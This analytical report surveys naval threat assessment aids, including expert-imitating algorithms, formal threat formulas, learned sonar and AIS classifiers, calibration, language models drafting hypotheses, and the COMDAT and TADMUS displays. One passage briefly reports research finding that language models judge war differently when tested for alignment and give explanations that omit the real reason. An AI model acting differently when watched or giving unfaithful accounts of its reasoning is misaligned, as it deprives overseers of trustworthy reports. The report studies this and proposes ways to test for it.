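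Even a perfect correlation would show only that the program rates aircraft as experts do. Suppose experts rate ten aircraft 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and one of the two they rated 2 is an attacker. A program that copied all ten ratings would have a correlation of 1. A program that copied the other nine but correctly gave the attacker a 7 would be better, yet its correlation would be 0.69, slightly below that of the Navy's algorithm.

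Some evidence suggests that the algorithm's ratings reflected real danger. Like the experts, it rated enemy tracks significantly higher than friendly ones. But it could do so on average and still make serious mistakes about individual aircraft, and Liebhaber and Feher give no rates for missed attackers or false alarms.

A simulation can also hide errors that it shares with the software it tests. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* drew on related research that listed 22 factors for identifying aircraft, with the values typical of friendly, neutral and hostile ones. If every simulated aircraft behaved as such a list predicts, software built from the same list would look accurate even if the list was wrong.

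A program that imitates experts applies the same rules throughout a long watch, and officers are more likely to understand a ranking that resembles their own. But the resemblance weakens oversight. An officer and a program that start with the same six cues and stop at the same point will tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right. A program that used every available cue for every aircraft, and showed the officer which ones he or she had skipped, would probably be more helpful.

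### A formal model of threat

Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues (2009), in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, took a different approach. They wrote down what threat should depend on, for combat between aircraft, and used Dempster-Shafer theory to handle the uncertainty. Threat runs from 0 to 10 and is the sum of two scores:

Threat = hostile intent (0 to 6) + capability (0 to 4)

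Capability combines the range of the aircraft's weapons with how imminent an attack could be, judged from its distance, heading and speed. Hostile intent has its own formula:

Hostile intent = evasive manoeuvres + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly platform

Each item on the right is 0 or 1. The designers counted a fire-control radar double because it directs weapons. Only the last item reflects identity, and it depends on IFF, the flight plan and the type of aircraft. Under the rules, a correct IFF reply indicates a friend with 95 to 100 per cent confidence, while a missing reply indicates a non-friendly aircraft with only 10 to 30 per cent confidence.

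The approach differs from the Navy's model of its personnel in several ways:

| | Model of Navy personnel | Benavoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A template for one type of aircraft | All inputs unknown |
| Evidence used | Six cues, with more after a surprise | Every available input |
| Effect of a conflict | Lowers the fit but leaves the template in place | Changes the probability of each threat level |
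| Source of the weights | What people looked at, and how early | The designers' judgement |
| Check on the results | Ratings from experienced personnel | The designers' intuition |

The formal model uses no template, and it gives the same answer in whatever order the evidence arrives. It also represents ignorance by giving each of the 11 threat levels a probability of 0.09 when there is no information. The average is then 5 out of 10, the same as for a well-observed aircraft of moderate threat, so a display would need to show the spread of probabilities to distinguish the two.

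But the model has no better basis in actual outcomes than the Navy's algorithm. Benavoli and colleagues tried cases in which all the evidence pointed to high threat, all of it pointed to low threat, or there was none, and found that the results agreed with the inputs and with what they call "our intuition". Of the three inputs they compared, the fire-control radar affected the result most, which they acknowledge is unsurprising because they had given it the largest weight.

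The formula can also give wrong ratings that a person would notice. A friendly fighter that practises an attack during a period of tension could score 4 for intent: 1 for manoeuvring, 2 for its radar and 1 for the political climate. A hostile aircraft flying straight in peacetime with its radar off would score 1, for being non-friendly. If both had the highest capability, the friendly fighter would rate 8 and the hostile aircraft 5.

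After consulting naval experts, Hammond adapted the model for ships and gave intent less weight. Intent supplies up to 60 per cent of the total in the original model. In Hammond's version, its equivalent supplies up to 39 per cent and capability up to 44. Neither set of weights comes from records of real attacks, so a designer's preference could change which of two aircraft a crew sees ranked higher.

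The rest of Hammond's total comes from a term for firing constraints, such as bad weather or a risk of hitting friendly forces, which should lower an aircraft's priority. But the published formula adds this term, and the list of variables gives its highest value to the tightest constraints, so a programmer who followed both literally would raise the priority instead. Even if this were corrected, an officer who saw only a lower ranking could not tell whether the aircraft was less dangerous or just harder to engage. Hammond presents the model as a prototype and cautions that the software has not been rigorously tested.

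### Why intent is harder to infer than identity

An aircraft's identity can be difficult to establish, but sensors can detect physical evidence of it, such as a radar signal or an IFF reply. A crew can also calculate proximity. Hammond's measure is the time an aircraft needs to reach its closest point to the ship plus the time it would then need to turn and reach the ship. If the unknown aircraft is on course to pass eight nautical miles away, this comes to 4.9 minutes plus one minute, whether it is an airliner or a bomber.

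Sensors do not measure a pilot's intent. Hammond calls intent the most difficult factor to assess and largely subjective, because it depends on behaviour, location and the political climate. Different intentions can also produce the same behaviour. For example, an aircraft descending towards a ship may be attacking it or approaching an airport behind it.

Researchers often make the problem manageable by replacing intent with something they can measure. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) treats intent largely as destination. In one example with two tracked objects, the program calculated a better than even chance that one was heading for a protected area up to 20 to 30 seconds before it arrived, and correctly ruled out the other. An aircraft at 480 knots would cover about three to four nautical miles in that time. The warning is useful, but destination alone can't distinguish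 an attacker from a lost airliner heading for the same place.

Bhutia and colleagues label a target's intent according to its type and whether its behaviour counts as attacking. Their program's 93 per cent accuracy on intent therefore measures how well it reproduces their own labels. Showing that the labels are right would require evidence of what real pilots intended, and such evidence is rare.

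*Improving Maritime Situational Awareness by Fusing Sensor Information and Intelligence* (Van den Broek, Neef and colleagues, 2011) describes a Bayesian method that compares rival explanations of a vessel's mission, such as trade, fishing, smuggling or piracy. Each new indicator changes the probability of every explanation. For example, smuggling would become more likely if a cargo ship headed for a different port from the one in its AIS broadcast.

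The method avoids the Navy participants' habit of staying with one template, but it treats the indicators as independent, so it could count two signs of the same event as separate evidence. Van den Broek and colleagues also warn that a security operation may have too little data for a sufficiently certain result. Pirates and smugglers hide among ordinary traffic, and a crew may see thousands of harmless vessels for each one that poses a threat.

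Hammond renamed "hostile intent" as "attack possibility" in the ship model because the old name implied knowledge of what the enemy meant to do. Displays should likewise show observations such as "closing, fire-control radar on", which an officer can check against the original reports, instead of "hostile intent: high", which hides both the observations and the inference from them.

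## Replacing written rules with learned models

The threat formulas in the previous section used weights that designers chose or that researchers derived from officers' habits. A learned model gets its weights from examples instead. A neural network, for instance, is a program made of many simple calculations with adjustable weights. Developers give it thousands of recordings or images along with the correct answers. The network produces an answer for each example, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can often classify examples that were not in its training data.

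Nobody has to write a rule for what a Cherry-class shaft sounds like, but there is also no rule to look up in the finished network, because its knowledge is spread across all its parameters.

The same approach can replace written rules at most steps between a raw report and a judged threat:

| Task | Input | Training data | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sonar | A few seconds of sound | Recordings labelled by type of ship | A probability for each type | Poor results on ships absent from the training data |
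| Classifying radar | The strength and pattern of an echo | Echoes from known aircraft and ships | A probability for each type | Errors when a familiar aircraft appears from an unfamiliar angle |
| Classifying images | Camera or sonar pictures | Pictures that people have labelled | A type, with a probability | Errors in new weather or over a new kind of seabed |
| Flagging odd behaviour | A ship's positions, speeds and courses | Normal voyages, often with invented odd ones | A score for how unusual the voyage is | Many false alarms about harmless ships |
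| Ranking threats | Tracks, labels and sensor reports | Experts' ratings or simulated attacks | An ordered list | The experts' or the simulation's mistakes |
| Drafting hypotheses | Written reports from several sources | Very large collections of text | Proposed explanations in prose | A plausible claim that the reports don't support |

### Why navies want learned models

Navies now record more sound than people can listen to. Defense News' *France turns to AI for signals analysis in underwater acoustics war* (2024) reports that the French Navy's acoustic centre in Toulon gathered about 1 terabyte of data in 2020 and 10 in 2024. According to the centre's head, Vincent Magnan, two expert analysts need more than 40 working days to go through 12 days of recordings. Software from the French company Preligens extracts the useful signals in four to five hours, and people then need five or six days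 to analyse them.

That is a large saving, but the analysts hear only what the software passes on. Magnan's figures don't show how many useful signals the software discards. The centre could estimate this by having analysts listen to a random sample of the rejected sound.

Learned models can also use patterns that no expert has written down, whereas HASP could use only what its experts were able to put into words. *ONCship* (2026) describes networks trained on recordings from Canadian hydrophones to identify individual ships by their sound. The first guess was right more than 53 per cent of the time, and the correct ship was among the top five guesses almost 70 per cent of the time. It is hard to imagine anyone writing rules that tell thousands of merchant ships apart. A network can also combine many faint clues, each too weak to trigger a rule.

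### Familiar ships and new ships

A classifier can look better than it is if it recognises individual ships. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) studied this with recordings from two hydrophones off Canada's west coast. They used AIS broadcasts to label the sound of ships within two kilometres, cut it into five-second pieces and turned each piece into a picture of frequency against time, much like HASP's sonograms. They then took networks that had learned to classify ordinary photographs and trained them to sort these pictures into cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers, tugs and background noise.

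Researchers usually test such a network on a random share of the recordings. The same tanker can then appear in both the training and the test data, so a network that remembers this particular ship will get the answer right without having learned what tankers sound like. Hashemi and colleagues compared this with a stricter test in which every test ship was new. They did so on their own data and on two older datasets, with these results for one type of network:

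| Dataset | Accuracy when ships overlap | Accuracy when all test ships are new |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

The 67 per cent was the best result on new ships in their own data, where guessing would score 20 per cent. Doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound added about one. If that trend continued, gaining ten points would take about 16 times as many ships.

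This matters to a navy because the submarine it most wants to recognise may be one it has rarely recorded. An accuracy figure means little unless the crew knows whether the test included ships from the training data.

### Odd voyages and rare attacks

A different problem for programs that flag unusual ship movements is that confirmed examples are scarce. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) notes that public AIS data lacks anomaly labels and that expert labels are costly and subjective.

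In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) took 858 real cargo voyages in the Baltic and created 858 artificial anomalous ones by bending routes or nearly doubling a ship's speed close to an undersea cable. For each voyage, they calculated features such as its length compared with the shortest navigable route, how much the speed varied and how long the ship spent near cables. They used these features to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

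In the final test, the program raised false alarms on 38 of 172 normal voyages and missed 49 of 171 odd ones. Half of the test voyages were odd, but at sea very few are. If 10 voyages in 10,000 were truly suspicious, the program would flag about seven of them at the same error rates, along with some 2,200 harmless ones. A watch officer would soon stop looking at the alerts. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the program would also miss more of the ten suspicious voyages.

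The program also learned its designers' idea of odd behaviour. A real saboteur might behave differently, and Oliva and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real anomalies.

The shortage is worse for threat ranking, because attacks on warships are rare and each is different. Developers can train a network on experts' ratings, but it will probably copy the experts' habits, including their tendency to explain surprises away. They can also train it on simulated attacks, but then it depends on the simulation being right. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US defence department was still looking for AI to reduce the confusion in missile defence.

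### Startle and Sycoiea

The Royal Navy tried AI for air defence at sea in May 2021, during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster carried two programs, Startle and Sycoiea.

Startle, by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations. Naval Technology describes it as imitating how mammals learn to fear something. The software reacts quickly to a possible threat, then directs other systems to check whether the threat is real. This is sensible because a fast first alarm does less harm if a second source has to confirm it.

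Sycoiea, by CGI, then evaluates threats and assigns weapons to them. Scott (2021) gives its full name as System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment and calls both programs tactical decision aids. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* describes the trial as an operational experiment against a supersonic missile threat, so it was not service use.

The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) quotes Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of HMS Lancaster, who said he identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room!" His comment is encouraging about speed, but neither announcement gives error rates. An exercise with incoming missiles is also a better test of whether software detects a missile than of whether it wrongly flags an airliner as a threat.

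It is also unclear how far either program relies on learned models rather than written rules. The Royal Navy calls them "artificial intelligence and machine learning applications", a description that does not specify which judgements come from training data. An officer would need to know, because only written rules can be read and corrected line by line.

### Trials and service use in 2025 and 2026

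Learned classification is closest to routine use in French mine hunting. Naval Today's *French Navy inaugurates first naval drone flotilla* (2026) reports that the flotilla opened at Brest on 2 December 2026, with a control centre from the French company Thales. The drones' sonar takes six views of the seabed in one pass, and AI-supported software called MiMap helps operators decide which objects are mines.

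Thales claims a classification accuracy of 99 per cent, but that figure alone doesn't show how many mines the system misses. On a seabed with 10,000 objects, ten of which are mines, a program that called everything harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate and would miss every mine. A navy needs separate figures for missed mines and false alarms, preferably from a seabed that was not in the training data.

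The US Navy tested SensorMAX, a system for finding submarines, near Hawaii in July 2026. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), two helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, and the software helped their crews identify what the sonobuoys picked up. A crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey quotes a Lockheed engineer as saying that SensorMAX cut initial detection time by seven and a half minutes in an earlier test against a training target. The engineer thinks SensorMAX is ready for operations, but the Navy was not discussing its immediate plans.

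Other projects range from software already running ashore to contracts only just signed:

| Project | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preligens sonar software, France | Filtering underwater recordings | Used on recordings ashore in 2024, with deployment on submarines planned for 2025 |
| SensorMAX, United States | Identifying submarines by sound | Trial in July 2026 |
| Brest drone flotilla, France | Classifying mines | Entering service in December 2026 |
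| Maritime Operations Centers, United States | Combining data and proposing courses of action | Some functions active ashore in 2026 |
| Atlantic Net, United Kingdom | Detecting submarines with drones and sensors | Agreement announced in November 2026 |
| Naval Group and Thales, France | Identifying drone swarms and ballistic missiles | In development in 2026 |

The American entry rests on two officers' remarks. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* repeats a rear admiral's statement that AI products in the centres are already active, while Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, quotes a vice admiral who described the integration as still under way. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* covers the British project, and LeMagIT's *IA de défense* covers the partnership between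 Thales and the shipbuilder Naval Group.

### Correcting a network by retraining it

A crew can fix a rule-based system by deleting the bad rule. A network contains no rules, so someone has to correct it by supplying new examples and training it again.

When a new sound turned up during the SensorMAX trial, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopters by radio. Lockheed Martin says the retraining took under five minutes. The US Navy wants something similar for ships, and FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) describes a kit that collects data on board so that the Navy can retrain its models during operations.

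This makes a network easier to correct than it first appears, but updates can also introduce errors. If an operator labels a fishing boat's engine as a submarine, every aircraft that receives the update will get the mistake. Training on new sounds can also make a network worse at recognizing old ones. A crew has to retest an updated model to find out what changed, whereas they could see this directly after deleting a written rule. Five minutes is enough to retrain a small model but leaves little time for that test.

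### What "90 per cent hostile" should mean

Most learned classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model rates 200 contacts as 90 per cent likely to be hostile, and 140 of them (70 per cent) prove hostile. The model is overconfident, because about 180 would have proved hostile if it were calibrated.

The difference could change a label. With the invented losses from the NATO example, "hostile" is clearly the best label at 90 per cent, but at 70 per cent "hostile" and "suspect" are equally good.

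Recalibration corrects the probabilities by using contacts whose identity the navy has established and that played no part in training. The simplest fix is to show 70 whenever the model produces 90. A common method called temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities together. For a choice between hostile and not hostile, it converts each probability p into log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts the result back:

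L = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T))

For p = 0.9, L is 2.20. Dividing this by a T of 2.59 gives 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The same T lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.85 and one of 0.60 to 0.54. In practice, designers choose the T that best fits all the test contacts, so the correction may be slightly off for any one group.

As *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out, temperature scaling changes the confidence without changing the answer. All 200 contacts are still labelled "probably hostile", and the officer still does not know which 60 are harmless. The corrected figure is also an estimate based on 200 contacts, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 64 and 76 per cent.

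The correction can fail badly when the ship moves. Suppose it sails into a busy strait with ten times as many harmless contacts for each hostile one, and the model rates each kind of contact as it did before. For every 140 hostile contacts it rates at 90 per cent, it will now give the same rating to 600 harmless ones instead of 60. Only 19 per cent of the contacts with that rating are hostile, but the recalibrated display still shows 70 per cent. NATO's method has a setting for the expected traffic, which a crew can change. A learned model picks up the traffic mix from its training data, so its designers need to add such a setting.

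New conditions can also change what the sensors pick up. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images, some with simulated cloud. On two of the datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy for networks trained on such images averaged about 2 percentage points under clear skies and 44 under heavy cloud. Temperature scaling could not correct this. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

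Sonar and radar differ from satellite images, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But the cause probably does, because a correction calculated in one set of conditions isn't based on data from another.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard, in which the software decides the cases where its confidence score is high and refers the rest to a person. Under the heaviest cloud, the networks were right only 15 per cent of the time, but their confidence scores stayed so high that they referred almost no cases. A watch officer who reviewed only the contacts marked "uncertain" would have missed nearly all the errors.

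Deception is harder still, because an opponent can try to look like the contacts a model rates as harmless. A score of 5 per cent may have been accurate for past traffic. If a hostile ship now imitates a merchant ship, it may get the same score, and past data can't show how often this happens. Low scores therefore need occasional independent checks too, especially for contacts that could do serious harm.

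### Language models that draft hypotheses

A language model is a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a radar summary, an intercepted message and an intelligence report, it can write several explanations of what is going on. HASP, by contrast, could produce only the kinds of explanation its rules covered. Language models therefore seem well suited to the unusual situations that worried Dillard.

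Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, ran a small test with GPT-4, a model that first came out in 2023. The task was to work out a fictional terrorist plot from ten documents, and an answer key listed 15 hypotheses and the facts behind them. They compared the model with earlier results from untrained people recruited online:

| Analyst | Hypotheses found, out of 15 | Relevant facts found |
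|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-4, asked for hypotheses directly | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4, taken through the task in steps | 3 | 9 |

When asked directly, the model found more than twice as many hypotheses as the people did, but it gave few of the supporting facts and none in full. One analysis reduced a detailed record of cheques and bank accounts to the statement that two people had "financial ties". An officer could check the detailed version against the original record, but would have little idea how to check the summary. Making the model list facts first improved the evidence but lost most of the hypotheses. The test used one plot and an old model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

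*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 988 cases from six fields, none of them military. The researchers used software to remove the conclusions from finished documents, such as accident reports and research papers, then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from what was left. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. It also judged hypotheses extracted from the original human-written documents, without being told which they were.

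Three models ranked above the human-derived hypotheses overall: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in safety investigations, which are probably the closest of the six fields to a watch officer's work.

These results are impressive, and newer models will probably do better. But the judge scored qualities such as insight, variety and use of the evidence, and none of its six criteria measured whether a hypothesis was true. Operations room staff would need to know how often the list includes the true explanation, and how often a false one at the top draws attention away from it.

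Most military experiments have studied planning, which comes after hypothesis generation. In 2025, the US Air Force had software and human operators devise courses of action for battle problems. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable. These figures compare the best system with typical human performance. The Air Force describes the tools only as AI and machine learning, so the result may not apply to language models.

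The US Navy intends to go further. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a 2026 strategy that calls for warships to carry language models that work even when communications are cut. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't fully do what their users intend.

### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

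HASP's rule traces recorded the steps that produced its conclusions. A language model's explanations are far easier to read, but the model generates them by the same process as its answers, and they can leave out the factor that determined the answer.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports one such influence in its title. If a model's judgement about a war depends on whether the model is being tested, an explanation that lists only military facts is incomplete. The paper cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which calls such explanations "unfaithful".

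A crew or a test team can check a model's explanation by changing the evidence. Suppose the model concludes that the unknown aircraft is probably hostile and gives the intercepted radar signal as its reason. The team removes the signal and runs the model again. If the answer stays the same, the signal may not have mattered, or the other evidence may have been strong enough without it. The team then restores the signal and removes the old intelligence report, which the explanation did not mention. If the answer changes to "neutral", the report was decisive and should have been in the explanation.

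The same test works on a sonar or radar classifier, which may offer no explanation. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so the team should repeat each version several times. That is easy ashore, but a crew with only five minutes will have to rely on tests done beforehand. During the watch, it is probably safer for the software to link every claim to the original report, so an officer can check the evidence even when the model's reasons are unreliable.

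## How watch officers inspect and correct the machine's picture

A link from each claim to its original report helps an officer find a mistake, but the officer also needs a way to correct it. Engineers and human factors researchers in Canada's COMDAT (Command Decision Aiding Technology) project worked on this problem for the Halifax-class frigates from 2000 to 2007. The engineers built a demonstrator, an experimental program that fused data from several sensors, and the researchers wrote an operating concept for how a crew would work with a more capable version.

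The concept changes the crew's habits as little as possible. According to Matthews and colleagues, officers would keep their existing authority over labels, and the software would assign a label by itself only where operators had allowed it. The researchers hoped this caution would maximise operators' trust. Chalmers's goal of calibrated trust seems better, because maximum trust is appropriate only for a program that never makes mistakes.

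### The COMDAT operating concept

Under the concept, a crew would work out the unknown aircraft's type as follows:

1. The software combines the sensor reports and proposes one or more types, with the evidence for them.
2. An operator reviews the proposals. If authorised, the operator can accept one and send it to the ship's command system. Otherwise the operator reports it up the chain of command and sends it once a superior agrees.
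3. If none of the proposals seems right, the operator can reject them and pick another type from the software's database.
4. The operator can add information that the crew has and the software lacks, such as a lookout's description. The concept calls this Operator-As-Input, and the software treats the information much like a sensor report.
5. The software recalculates. The operator can undo the change after seeing the result, and so can safely try out an idea.
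6. Meanwhile, the software keeps a separate assessment that leaves out the operator's input. If the two clearly disagree, it presents the conflicting evidence.

COMDAT's analysts had found that the planned algorithm's main weakness was that it never received the context and behaviour that crews relied on. Operator-As-Input deals with this weakness.

Under the concept, a contact's course and speed go straight from the tracker to the command system, while its type and allegiance normally need an operator's approval. This is reasonable, since nobody could approve every position update. But the software also matches radar signals to tracks automatically, so a wrong match can go unreviewed.

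Matthews and colleagues recommend displaying a matrix of the possible matches between ESM intercepts and tracks. In the earlier example of two aircraft and one bearing, it could show 0.82 for aircraft A and 0.18 for aircraft B. An operator could then question the match before considering the type.

### Why the software keeps a separate assessment

Suppose the sensor evidence gives a belief of 0.60 that the unknown aircraft is a maritime patrol aircraft and leaves 0.40 on "unknown". An officer knows that a scheduled flight is due on this route and enters "airliner", which the software gives a weight of 0.9. Two new pieces of sensor evidence then arrive, a radar signal and a turn typical of a search pattern. Each puts 0.5 on "patrol aircraft" and 0.5 on "unknown". Dempster's rule gives these beliefs:

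| Evidence so far | Patrol aircraft, sensors alone | Patrol aircraft, with the officer's input | Airliner, with the officer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor evidence | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Radar signal added | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Turn added | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

After the radar signal, an officer who saw only the combined result would see "airliner" still well ahead at 0.64. But all the support for "airliner" comes from the officer's own entry, and the sensor data now point to a patrol aircraft at 0.80. Without the separate assessment, the officer could easily mistake his or her own opinion for independent confirmation.

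The warning would be more useful when the sensor evidence has grown noticeably stronger since the officer's decision, as it does in this example when the radar signal arrives. The two assessments disagree as soon as the officer types "airliner", but the officer already knows that, so a warning then would be a nuisance.

Separation also prevents double counting. If the officer had accepted the original proposal of a patrol aircraft, and the software had treated the acceptance as new evidence with a weight of 0.9, belief would have jumped from 0.60 to 0.96 although the officer had added no information. The concept reserves Operator-As-Input for information that the software can't get in other ways, so a program that followed it would have to distinguish an officer's agreement with a proposal from a report that the officer has seen the aircraft.

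Undoing an entry also becomes simpler. If the officer withdraws "airliner" four minutes after entering it, the software should remove only that entry and keep the rest. Restoring the earlier picture would discard everything the sensors have reported since. If the officer has made no other entries, the separate assessment is already the result needed.

However, the separate assessment is independent only of the officer. It uses the same tracks and matches as the combined one, so if the radar signal came from another aircraft, both contain the error.

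### What the demonstrator lacked

Navy experts reviewed the design twice. In the later, more thorough review, a cross-section of operations room personnel gave it moderate to strong endorsement and suggested minor improvements. But they were judging a mock-up, and the project delivered the design as an interactive PowerPoint presentation. The demonstrator lacked the fusion functions the concept needed, and no crew tested the concept in a realistic trial. Operators liked the idea, but it is unknown whether they would notice the conflicting evidence during a busy watch and change their minds.

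The demonstrator's own interface was a step backwards. Its designers copied the frigates' existing system, with what Matthews and colleagues call "all its known flaws", and didn't use the style guide the project had written for them. One reviewer raised problems with how the demonstrator numbered tracks and showed certainty, and with operators' access to the sensor data behind a fused track. Matthews and colleagues thought the review gave these problems too little weight because it didn't separate them from trivial ones such as misaligned text.

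They also list ten improvements to the interface, but the project implemented none of them. One was to put all the information about a contact, including the evidence for its type, in one place. Canada's defence research agency (DRDC, 2011) reports that some of the work did influence the frigates' mid-life upgrade, and that a later Canadian programme, INCOMMANDS, continued to design decision aids and displays for the same ships.

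### Evidence for and against in the TADMUS display

The US Navy made more progress with a display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It came from the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which the Navy started in response to the Vincennes shootdown. In earlier tests with existing equipment, officers had mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and had remembered a climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse. They had also stuck to their first judgement of a contact whatever information came in later.

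*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) distinguishes a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows what is known and why it matters. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out the reasons before obeying. The TADMUS designers therefore built mainly status displays and let officers call up the raw data for any contact. Officers who tried early versions had asked for that data when deciding whether to fire.

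Several parts of the screen reduced what an officer had to remember. One plotted an aircraft's past height and range alongside the reach of its weapons and the ship's. Another showed the actions the rules of engagement called for, and the earliest and latest times at which each would work. A later version used an arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. It also showed the age of each alert instead of the time it occurred, so that an officer could spot old information without having to calculate its age.

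The most important part for checking a judgement was a panel called Basis for Assessment. It showed the software's assessment of a contact as a threat or a non-threat, with the evidence for and against it, what was still unknown, and what the officer would have to assume in order to accept it. For the unknown aircraft, such a panel might contain:

| | If it is a threat | If it is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
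| Evidence for | Closing on the ship, no IFF reply, military radar signal | Flight path like a civil aircraft's |
| Evidence against | Flight path like a civil aircraft's | Closing on the ship, no IFF reply, military radar signal |
| Unknown | Whether it carries weapons | Whether its transponder works |
| Assumptions | It is armed, and the radar signal is its own | Its transponder has failed, and the radar signal came from another aircraft |

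The assumptions row is probably the most useful, because it shows the crew what to check next. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a contact that is a threat only if it carries a weapon, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. To check the table's assumption about the radar, someone would go back to the original bearings.

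This works only if the designers thought of the right assumptions. The panel had a fixed set of possible conclusions, and each piece of data pointed to one of them. None of these conclusions covered a track that mixes reports from two aircraft, and the rules for combining evidence about allegiance had the same gap.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, explains that the display's algorithms were meant to process information the way experts do. They could therefore share experts' blind spots, as the threat-ranking algorithm could, but the evidence panel at least partly avoids this problem. It lists all the evidence behind an assessment, including items an officer might have stopped looking for after settling on an explanation.

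### The TADMUS experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, two with the display added to its usual equipment and two without. Many contacts appeared in a short time, and a good number were hard to interpret. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios so that practice would not favour either condition.

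In the tests, officers used an earlier version of the display than the one the paper mainly describes. It had no built-in map, so they had to find each contact again on a separate screen. It also had a panel comparing contacts with typical threats, which the designers later dropped because officers didn't like it or use it as intended.

| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and midway | Significantly more |
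| Critical contacts identified, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning contacts or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Messages clarifying something | No overall difference |

The significance threshold was 5 per cent. For critical contacts, the researchers compared each team's choices with those of five independent experts. The early advantage matters even though it later disappeared, because a crew that recognises a dangerous contact sooner has more ways to respond.

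The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but its results section doesn't support this. The significant fall was in messages that passed on sensor data. Clarifications made up about a fifth of all messages, and their overall share did not differ with and without the display. Teams with the display made fewer clarifications about speed, height and radar signals, and slightly more about ambiguous orders. In *Assessing individual contributions to Collaborative Problem Solving* (2019), Swiecki, Ruis and colleagues also read the experiment as showing no significant difference in clarifications. They say the same of tactical actions, which is true of warnings and illumination but not of defensive actions.

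The fall in sensor messages is only just significant, with t(15) = 2.16 against a threshold of about 2.13. The 15 degrees of freedom suggest 16 pairs of observations, but there were only eight teams, and two pairs from the same team are not fully independent. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the statistic implies.

Reducing the number of messages also has a drawback. Pointing at a radar signal on the tested display could bring up a line such as "EW emitter verified as Cyrano IV, associated with F-1 aircraft. Threat: Exocet." Hutchins and colleagues consider it an advantage that the officer no longer has to ask the electronic warfare operator. But the line links the radar to an aircraft and a missile without stating whether the signal belongs to this track. An operator answering the officer's question might have added that the bearing was poor.

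The most serious gap is that Morrison and colleagues report no measure of wrong engagements. In a scenario with four attackers and 20 harmless aircraft, a team that defends the ship against three attackers will outscore a team that defends it against two, even if the first team also shoots down an airliner. The display might have helped officers tell attackers from airliners, or it might have made them readier to act against any aircraft. The unchanged rate of warnings and illumination is slight evidence against the second explanation, since teams that were readier to act would probably have used both more often. After the session, the officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this was only their opinion.

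The experiment does not show how much the evidence panel contributed, because the researchers didn't have the resources to test each panel separately. Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to the display 66 per cent of the time, mostly to the upper half, which was designed for quick decisions. The evidence panel was in the lower half.

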